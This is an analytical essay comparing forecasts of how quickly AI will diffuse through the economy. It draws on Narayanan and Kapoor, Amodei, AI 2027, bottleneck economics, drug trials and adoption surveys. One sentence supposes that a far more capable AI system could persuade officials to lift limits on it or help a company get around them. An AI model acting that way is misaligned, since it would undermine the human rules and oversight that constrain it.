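Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a safety limit is a hospital tool that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that often kills. The tool is offered by Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, and it seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against about 38,000 stays in their own hospital. It missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false, according to Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021).

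One possible reason, according to the University of Michigan's later study *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), is that some of the data behind the predictions may reflect what doctors already suspect. For example, if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks septic, the order itself may raise the patient's score, and any resulting alert gives the doctor no new information.

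The case is good evidence that a model can fail when it moves from a developer's tests to a ward, but much weaker evidence that concern for safety slows adoption. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the tool did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, and that no independent validation had appeared when the Michigan researchers began theirs. Hospitals had quickly adopted it anyway, and the benefit did not follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices, to enforce caution where errors are costly, but it can do so only for products the regulator examines.

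Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, Narayanan and Kapoor write, even though the enormous costs of failing to modernise it have become apparent. Individual controllers can't just install better software, because controllers, pilots and airports all have to work with the same system, and planes have to keep landing while engineers replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect users' behaviour to change slowly but fairly predictably. They are much less sure when people will solve coordination problems like this one or reform institutions that have stopped adapting.

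But few institutions are as hard to change as air traffic control. It has no competitors and cannot close for a weekend, and one error may kill hundreds of people. Cotra told Narayanan that she, like Alexander, cares more about where the first explosive effects will appear, and slow fields are weak evidence about that.

### How electricity changed the factory

The best-known historical example of a long delay is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan uses as an analogy for organisational change. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Machines had to be placed where the shaft could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Factories often had several floors to keep the shafts short, and the buildings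 had to be strong enough to support the shafts.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained little because the building and the work stayed the same. Next they divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft, so they could stop one group without stopping the rest.

The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and repair or move one machine while the others kept running.

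In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow electrification of American factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and it took roughly another two decades for them to supply half. If adoption followed a logistic curve, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 30 years at that pace. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. David attributed much of the delay to the money owners would have lost by tearing down old factories that still worked well enough. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design a good electric factory, and power had to become cheap.

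Other technologies also needed reorganisation before they brought gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, found that the gains from steam came in Britain only after 1830, about six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam required workers to move into factories, and information technology required firms to reshape their administration.

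The delays seem to have shortened. Electric motors took about four decades, and computers took about 25 years, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the American productivity revival of the mid-1990s. If that pattern holds, AI might take about 15 years, but three cases with debatable starting dates are a poor basis for a forecast.

The delay also differs between countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's ability to spread a technology through its whole economy depends largely on how widely it trains people in technical skills. It needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular workshop, as well as a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in industries such as chemicals, but the United States trained mechanical engineers more widely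 and spread new machinery through more of its economy. If Ding is right, governments can speed up diffusion, but only as fast as they can train people.

The lack of measurable gains so far is hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that, based on precedent, we would expect the same even from a technology that later proves transformative. Economists call one version of this pattern a productivity J-curve.

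### A technology that can help install itself

The critics have a good reason to doubt that AI must take as long as electricity did. AI can already do some of the work of planning a new factory and training its workers, which an electric motor could not do. More capable agents might do most of the installation themselves, as the argument for a hard take-off supposes. They could also do the work of the ordinary engineers whom Ding considers so important.

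Much of what delayed factories' switch to electricity also matters less for office work. Most offices already have the computers and connections they need, so a firm can use AI without abandoning a building. It may still have long software contracts and staff trained on the old system, but these are usually cheaper to replace than a factory.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. A light bulb raises productivity growth only until everybody has one, whereas the dynamo and the microscope have longer-lived effects. If AI speeds up discovery, as the microscope did, the history of the dynamo is a guide to only part of its effects.

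Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI rarely speeds up the steps that delay work. Earlier technologies have already made many office tasks quick, they argue, and regulation often protects the bottlenecks that remain. In competitive fields, the gains may also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft a motion in a minute, they may file ten times as many, and the judge has to read them all.

They also observe that AI companies help their customers with adoption. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had engineers working with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on recommendations for using pesticides. If AI could have installed itself in a business, OpenAI would have had less need to send people. But more capable agents might later take over this kind of work.

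The electrical analogy is strongest on the need to learn from trials. An AI system might propose a hundred ways to reorganise a clinic, but the clinic would still have to try one to find out whether patients got better care. The history of electricity gives only modest support to a forecast of decades for private offices, and it may understate the delay in public institutions. A factory owner could move the machines without asking anybody, but a court or a public hospital often needs new rules, a budget and the consent of its staff.

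### What self-improvement would leave in place

Alexander's deepest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Alexander and the other members of the AI Futures Project expect this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems capable enough to invalidate any estimate of what AI can't do. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay gave the subject so little space.

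Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles that matter, because many of them lie outside the AI system. A model would still need a regulator's approval to practise medicine, for example, however capable it became. In the original essay, they also expected AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that the process would be continuous but argues that it could still be fast.

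Cotra worries about a different sequence, in which AI companies use their systems almost entirely for research and put little effort into products. The public would then see few effects for several years, until a very general and robust system arrived that earlier products had not prepared them for. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment. But he says he would substantially revise many of his views if evidence showed that the companies were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money internally.

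Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". This is a large concession, because it makes their forecast about institutions depend partly on a technical question they had said mattered little.

It is nevertheless reasonable. Their argument shows that a better technical design does not by itself remove an outside limit, but it doesn't rule out that a far more capable system could persuade officials to lift the limit or help a company find a way around it.

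Some of the limits also exist only because people keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to it "(and should be)", and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A government that exempted AI from medical licensing would be ignoring their advice and making their forecast less accurate. Anyone who uses the forecast has to judge separately how likely governments are to follow the advice.

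Slow diffusion doesn't protect anybody from misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Thompson agreed with them that AI would affect the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. If such dangers forced governments to respond in a hurry, some institutions might have to change quickly even though few of them had adopted AI.

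### Why AI would not abolish bureaucracy

Some enthusiasts think AI will make government offices unnecessary. They believe a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's orders, which lose a little of their meaning at each layer of staff, and that AI agents would do exactly what the leader asked. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe how this idea influenced DOGE, the Trump administration's project to cut back the federal bureaucracy. One of them asked a person close to the project whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs then anyway.

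Farrell and Shalizi think this misunderstands what officials do. Officials often have to choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Depression, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. A computer can find the best option only after somebody has decided how much of one goal to give up for more of the other. People will keep fighting over that political decision however powerful the computer is.

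They also expect officials to fight over the information AI uses. Leaders in China have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and some officials manipulated the figures. If leaders relied on reports from language models instead, officials could start shaping the documents the models use.

Another difficulty is that a statistical model that does well on average tends to do worse on unusual cases. A caseworker who meets one may rethink how the rule should apply, whereas an algorithm may apply the pattern it learned and rate its answer as more certain than it is.

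Farrell and Shalizi think that AI will change bureaucracy. Language models could translate between the jargons of the army and the navy, whose different terms can cause serious failures when the two services work together. The models could also bring together facts scattered across an organisation, for instance in a filing cabinet in Nebraska and a database near Washington.

This is a strong argument that institutions will survive very capable AI, but it gives little indication of how quickly they will change. A ministry could keep all its political disputes and still hand most of its casework to agents within a year. Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict the outcome, and they allow that very large changes in the political economy may already be under way. Their point about rare cases also assumes that future systems will share the weaknesses of today's statistical models. Human officials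 make mistakes on rare cases too, so the systems' performance needs to be compared with theirs.

### From describing bottlenecks to removing them

Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved from explaining why change is slow to asking how to speed up its useful parts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, to study what connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, and they want serious reform so that institutions can keep serving their purpose.

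Kapoor and colleagues chart views on AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. They place themselves among those who take both seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the first seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, and therefore concentrate on slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. Other people understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and try to fit the technology around them.

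Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but think it should also consider whether computer simulation could replace some testing, and how regulators could change their procedures. They have also become less patient with some barriers. In 2025 they used self-driving cars to show how safety properly limits the speed of development, but they now criticise people who resist the cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

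This weakens the forecast of decades. If trials take years partly because of rules that a government could improve, the length of the delay is partly a political choice. The original forecast then applies best if institutions stay much as they are. But reform is slow, and as air traffic control shows, an obvious need for it may not be enough to bring it about.

Kapoor and colleagues also pay much more attention to self-improvement than Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025, when the pair thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda. They think most existing tests exaggerate that progress by using tasks with easily checked results, on which AI has improved fastest. In their own first tests, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that the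 agents could not yet do such research alone, but it is less informative about how much they speed up human researchers, who can choose the problems and discard bad results.

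## The case for fast change limited by its slowest steps

Dario Amodei thinks AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He bases this view on two exponential trends, which he described to Patel early in 2026 as growth in what AI models can do and, following from that, the models' spread through the economy.

Amodei had a hunch that within one to three years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He was less sure how long AI companies would then take to earn trillions of dollars a year. He thought it might take one or two years and could imagine five, although he doubted it would take that long.

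He thinks revenue from even such a system would grow only about three- to tenfold a year. If the number of users followed a logistic curve that started at that rate, adoption would go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in roughly two to four years. That is much faster than the roughly 30 years electric motors took, but slower than the one year or so a hard take-off would take. The estimate is rough because revenue also rises when existing users pay more.

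### Why a large firm adopts later than a start-up

Amodei's main example is Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Developers at both start-ups and large companies can set it up easily, but Amodei says start-ups and keen individuals adopt each new product many months before, say, a large food seller.

A large company that wants to adopt an AI product has to put it through legal review and check that it meets security and compliance rules. Its leaders have to decide that the product is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain it to managers two levels below them and plan how to give it to 3,000 developers. Somebody may also have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei notes that the model can do the rewriting, but a person still has to tell it to.

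This is also Amodei's reply to Patel, who had argued that AI is so easy to "hire" that when people blame slow diffusion, the real problem is that the model can't do the job. A start-up and a large company can buy the same model on the same day, so the model's limitations can't easily explain why one adopts it months after the other. But large firms often have older, more tangled code, on which the same model may do worse. Amodei conceded part of Patel's point. He doesn't believe that AGI already exists and is merely waiting to diffuse, and he said that if a "country of geniuses" existed, everyone in Washington would know.

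However, Claude Code is unusually easy to adopt. Programmers can often test its output within minutes, and a firm can start using it without changing who reports to whom. If legal review and budgeting delay even this tool by months, a hospital that wants AI to do some of its diagnosis should expect a longer delay.

Amodei sells AI, so he has an interest in predicting rapid adoption, but his spending reflects uncertainty about its timing. Data centres take a year or two to build, and he told Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for tenfold growth and that growth came a year late.

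### How the slowest steps limit a project

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. Cognitive work, such as analysis and design, takes 60 of them, and deliveries, physical tests and approvals take the other 40. If AI makes the cognitive work ten times as fast, that work takes 6 weeks and the project takes 46. If AI makes the cognitive work instantaneous, the project still takes 40 weeks.

| Speed of cognitive work | Other steps take 40 weeks | Other steps take 20 weeks | Other steps take 10 weeks |
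|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 100 weeks | 80 weeks | 70 weeks |
| Twice as fast | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Ten times as fast | 46 | 26 | 16 |
| Instantaneous | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Once cognitive work is ten times as fast, speeding it up further can save at most 6 weeks. Halving the time the other steps take would save 20 weeks and shorten the project to 26 weeks.

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. If a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. With p at 0.6, the project can never become more than 2.5 times as fast. Amodei cited the law when he described Anthropic's work. AI was already writing at least 90% of the lines of code there, but he estimated that coding models sped up the work overall by only 15–20%.

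The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody removes any of them. A manager who could order parts before the design was finished, or drop an unnecessary approval, would finish sooner than the table shows.

### Weak links in the economy

Some economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. They call a task a weak link if poor performance at it holds back everything that depends on it. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold.

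In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Productivity has risen far less, because people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet were introduced. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, those inventions may all have been needed just to keep growth at 2%.

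Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model in which people or machines can do each task. How much a weak link matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and doing some tasks without limit leaves total output finite. Suppose AI did without limit the tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. GDP would then be multiplied by:

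(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by about 19%. This gain is very sensitive to σ, rising to 50% at 0.5 and more than 200% at 0.75.

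"Nothing else changed" is also a strong assumption, because it means that people whose work AI takes over don't move to the tasks it can't do. If some of them became nurses or builders, those jobs would be less of a bottleneck and output would rise further.

Society can also change a great deal while GDP rises only a little. In this example, AI does all the cognitive work, which accounts for half of all wages, and almost every office would be unrecognizable, yet GDP rises by less than a fifth.

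#### Slow growth, then possibly an explosion

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop in automation, in which new ideas lead to better machines, which help produce more ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

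Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, but the path towards it is still informative. In the model, growth explodes only once AI has taken over the last weak links. If people kept 5% of tasks for ever, unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by about 3.6 at a σ of 0.3, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve. In the historical version, growth looks the same for the next 75 years with or without permanent weak links, so growth figures from that period can't show whether the weak links are permanent.

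The inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

Critics mostly dispute how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by contrast, argues that checking AI's work is the ultimate weak link, so even if AI did 99% of the execution, the 1% of oversight left to people would limit growth.

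### Can AI shorten the other steps?

Amodei and the economists agree that bottlenecks exist. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Missing data.** Cleverer physicists can't choose between theories of particles if no accelerator has produced the relevant measurements.
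- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first, but thinks AI will increasingly find ways around all of them except the laws of physics. It might develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or help improve how regulators run clinical trials. In the example of the 100-week project, the other 40 weeks would gradually shrink.

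Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how the speed of progress depends on the range of tasks AI can do. He assumes bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law, which is close to his earlier estimate for a typical research field. If machines became infinitely good at the research tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. It would be 4 times as fast if they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, 9 times as fast if they took over half, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%.

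These are upper limits, because they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely productive too. They still explain why two people who agree about AI's intelligence can make very different forecasts. If one expects AI to take over half of a research process and the other expects 90%, their maximum rates of progress differ 25-fold.

### The example of drug development

AI has already sped up the early stages of drug development. Scientists at GSK, Novartis, Eli Lilly and other large companies say it has cut by as much as half the time they need to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). The companies then have to prove that each drug works in patients, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that AI does little to shorten this task.

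Clinical trials have three main phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator:

| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Signs that it works, and side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
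| 3 | 300–3,000 | Benefit and safety at scale | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with an FDA decision due in early 2027, though people dispute how much AI contributed to it.

Faster drug discovery may only lengthen the queue for clinical trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares trials to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. If AI doubles the number of promising molecules but hospitals can't enrol more patients, many of the molecules will have to wait.

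#### Better drugs and shorter trials

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug extends life by only a few months, researchers need a huge study to tell its benefit from chance. The number of patients they need falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

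He therefore expects each drug to take about a year from start to finish, with AI developing many at once. This would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, by the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to faster trials. The COVID-19 vaccines are a favourable example for fast change, because the disease was spreading so fast that researchers soon saw which trial participants caught it, and governments treated approval as an emergency. A trial of a drug that slows dementia may have to last years even if the drug works very well, because dementia progresses slowly.

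#### Less waiting and fewer failures

Some of the delay is administrative rather than biological. In April 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that 45% of the time between a Phase 1 trial and an application for approval was "dead time", spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reports that the agency planned to monitor trials as they happened, and that its head of AI hoped to cut their total length by 20–40%.

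Suppose a drug spends four years in early research and eight in trials and review. If AI halves the research, the total falls from 12 years to 10. If the FDA also cuts the time for trials and review by 40%, the total falls to just under seven. Patients would benefit greatly, but developing a drug would still take years rather than months.

Companies also hope to run fewer trials that fail. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, reports that in July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT simulated a trial of a drug for muscular dystrophy and predicted little benefit. The real trial missed its goal two months later. This is weak evidence that the simulation works, because regulators approve only about 12% of candidates, so a prediction of failure would usually be right anyway. A reliable simulation would save a lot of money, but drugs that passed it would still need real trials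 unless regulators accepted the simulation instead.

Drug development therefore supports Amodei's claim that people can shorten some of the slow steps. It gives less support to his timetable, because the FDA had not yet achieved the savings it hoped for and nobody had shown that AI can design drugs with much larger effects.

### What the opposing camps accept

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* differ sharply about the long run, but much less about the next few years. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement with colleagues in the magazine *Asterisk*.

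In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that everything depends on "strong AGI". They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, they expect AI to behave as a normal technology. When AI automates one part of a job or of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Industries also hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust AI and build new workflows.

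Both camps also accept that:

- strong AGI, if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, would not be a normal technology
- AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing tests of its abilities, yet still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight in 2029
- strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI will be at least as important as the internet
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but AI should not yet control critical systems
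- rapid gains in capability inside a company would be dangerous if it kept them secret.

The two camps still disagree about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI. *AI 2027* argues that it can, by automating AI research, and in November 2025 the median dates of three of its authors were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The camps also disagree about how much high test scores reveal about useful work, and about how soon AI will be reliable. The *AI 2027* camp thinks developers will probably fix failures like the botched flight booking within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

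The agreement makes a hard take-off across the whole economy look unlikely before something close to strong AGI exists, since even some people who expect one do not expect it earlier. It is much weaker evidence about individual fields, because a system could fall well short of the best humans in general and still take over most of the work in software or translation. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

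Amodei's hunch about when very capable AI will arrive is close to the date in the original *AI 2027* scenario, but he expects the technology to meet many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Fast sectors next to slow ones

If bottlenecks limit the pace of change, some sectors should advance much faster than others. Benjamin Jones expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because almost all the work is cognitive. In drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experimental, even superintelligence might bring only modest gains.

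The bottleneck view is the only one of the three whose central prediction is a wide and lasting gap between sectors. A software company might reorganise around agents within a year, while a hospital might still use much the same procedures five years later. Supporters of the other two views accept that some sectors will move first, but their views imply smaller gaps. If AI removes its own barriers, slow sectors should change soon after fast ones. If safety, habits and organisational change hold back nearly every field, even the leading sectors should take decades.

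Such a gap would be hard to see in national statistics. As software and legal drafting became cheap, people would spend a larger share of their income on things that stayed expensive, such as nursing and housing. Economists call the underlying problem Baumol's cost disease, and Benjamin Jones argues that it makes overall growth depend more on the slow sectors than on the fast ones. GDP growth might therefore stay modest even during a hard take-off in several professions.

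Competition could make an industry change faster than its existing firms do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups, or firms that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might displace cautious rivals. A new insurer that used AI agents from its first day would not have to replace old software or retrain 3,000 employees. But competition would not help where newcomers can't enter, as with courts and tax offices.

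Slow sectors might also suffer from AI before they benefit from it. Charles Jones observes that weak links delay AI's gains but may hasten its dangers, because an attacker has to break only one link. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack a bank long before the bank had reorganised its work around AI.

The view would be wrong if hospitals and ministries changed within a year or so of software companies, or if software companies took decades to change. A gap of several years would support the view, provided both sectors had access to AI that could do most of their work. Otherwise the slower sector might lag only because it needs a better model, as Patel suspects.

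## Whether AI is being adopted faster than earlier technologies

American workers have adopted generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) much faster than they adopted the computer, and about as fast as the internet. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed adults used it for their job. This pace is still much slower than a hard take-off.

Other figures for AI adoption range from under 20% to almost 80%, and people use them to support opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting date they choose, whom they count and how much use they count as adoption.

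### Four technologies on one clock

The 45% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks people about their own use of AI at work and elsewhere. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who run it, write in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) that their first round, in August 2024, was the first nationally representative American survey of the subject. They have repeated it every quarter since.

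Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare these results with older statistics on three other technologies. They measure time from what they consider each technology's first usable product. For electricity, this is the line that carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896. For the personal computer, it is the Apple II and two rivals, which went on sale in 1977, and for the internet, its commercial opening in 1995. For AI, they choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019.

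| Technology | What the figures count | Level at each age |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Employed adults who used one at work | 25% at 7 years, 37% at 12, 46% at 16, 56% at 26 |
| Internet | Employed adults who used it at work | 16% at 2 years, 26% at 5, 42% at 6, still 42% at 8 |
| Generative AI | Employed adults who used it for their job | 33% at 5 years, 45% at 7 |
| Electric motors | Share of factories' mechanical power | 10% at 8 years |

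After seven years, AI adoption was 20 percentage points higher than computer adoption had been at the same stage, and roughly level with internet adoption. The computer took 16 years to reach the same share of workers. The comparison with electricity is much rougher because the electricity figures measure machinery rather than people.

The pattern at home is similar. Between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. About the same share of households had internet access after five years, but computers took 22 years to reach that share and electric service took 26.

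AI had a large advantage over the computer because people could use it on equipment they already owned. A clerk in 1984 could use a computer only if the employer had bought one, while most office workers in 2024 needed only to open a web page. AI's quick start was therefore due in large part to the slow spread of computers and the internet before it. Its adoption was still fast, but that speed is a poor guide to how quickly firms will reorganise their work, because they have nothing already in place that makes reorganising as easy as the web browser made using AI.

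Internet use at work jumped from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001, a rise so steep that a difference between surveys may explain part of it. It then did not rise in the next two years, so rapid growth to 45% doesn't mean that AI use will soon reach 90%.

### How the starting date changes the answer

Measuring AI adoption from GPT-2 is debatable and probably makes it look slower than it was. The computers of 1977 were finished products that anyone could buy, while GPT-2 interested mainly researchers and had little practical use in an office.

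Esposito and Zhang also date the technical breakthrough and the point when a product became the mass standard for both AI and the computer. For AI, they choose AlexNet, an image-recognition system that showed in 2012 how much neural networks could do, and the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For the computer, they choose the microprocessor of 1971 and the launch of the IBM PC in 1981.

| Start of the clock | Generative AI | Computer |
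|---|---|---|
| Technical breakthrough | 45% at 13 years | 25% at 13 years |
| First usable product | 45% at 7 years | 25% at 7 years |
| Mass standard | 45% at 3½ years | 25% at 3 years |

AI is well ahead of the computer from all three starting points. The gap hardly changes with the starting point because each technology took about six years to get from breakthrough to product and about four more to reach a mass standard.

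The starting date matters much more for the comparison with the internet. If we count from ChatGPT for AI and from the commercial opening for the internet, AI is far ahead, because the internet had reached only 26% of workers after five years. If we count from the breakthrough for both, the result depends on which breakthrough we choose for the internet. The internet reached 42% of workers in 2001, ten years after the World Wide Web opened to the public, and AI took longer than that after AlexNet. But if we count from 1969, when the network that became the internet connected its first computers, the internet took 32 years.

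People can also get almost any answer by dating the technologies from different stages of development. Someone who dates AI from AlexNet but the computer from the Apple II would compare 45% adoption for AI with about 40% for the computer at the same age, and might conclude that AI is not being adopted unusually fast.

Measuring adoption from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also introduces a bias. People remember that date as the beginning largely because ChatGPT became popular so quickly, and any technology's adoption looks fast when measured from the moment it became popular.

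We can avoid the problem by comparing how long each technology took to rise between the same two levels. Generative AI went from 33% of workers to 45% in about two years. Computers took roughly five years to cover the same range, if we assume steady growth between the surveys of 1984, 1989 and 1993. The internet went from 26% to 42% in about one year, at least according to the reported figures. Like counting from the first usable product, this comparison supports the conclusion that AI has spread faster than the computer but no faster than the internet.

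### Why American surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

At the end of 2025, three surveys taken within weeks of each other gave very different figures for AI adoption in the United States. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, explains that they mostly counted different things:

- About 18% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It counts a firm with three employees as much as one with 30,000.
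- About 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues.
- About 78% of workers were at firms that used AI, according to the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives. It gives each firm a weight that reflects its number of employees.

All three could be right. Suppose, for example, that an economy has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. Only the large firm uses AI, and only a tenth of its staff use it. Then 1% of firms and about 5% of workers use AI, and about 50% of workers are at a firm that uses it.

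The real American economy is lopsided in the same way. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

The 78% is also high partly because it counts any kind of AI, including older software that predicts sales. When the Atlanta survey asked executives specifically about large language models, the figure fell to 54%, only 13 points above the share of workers who said they used generative AI themselves.

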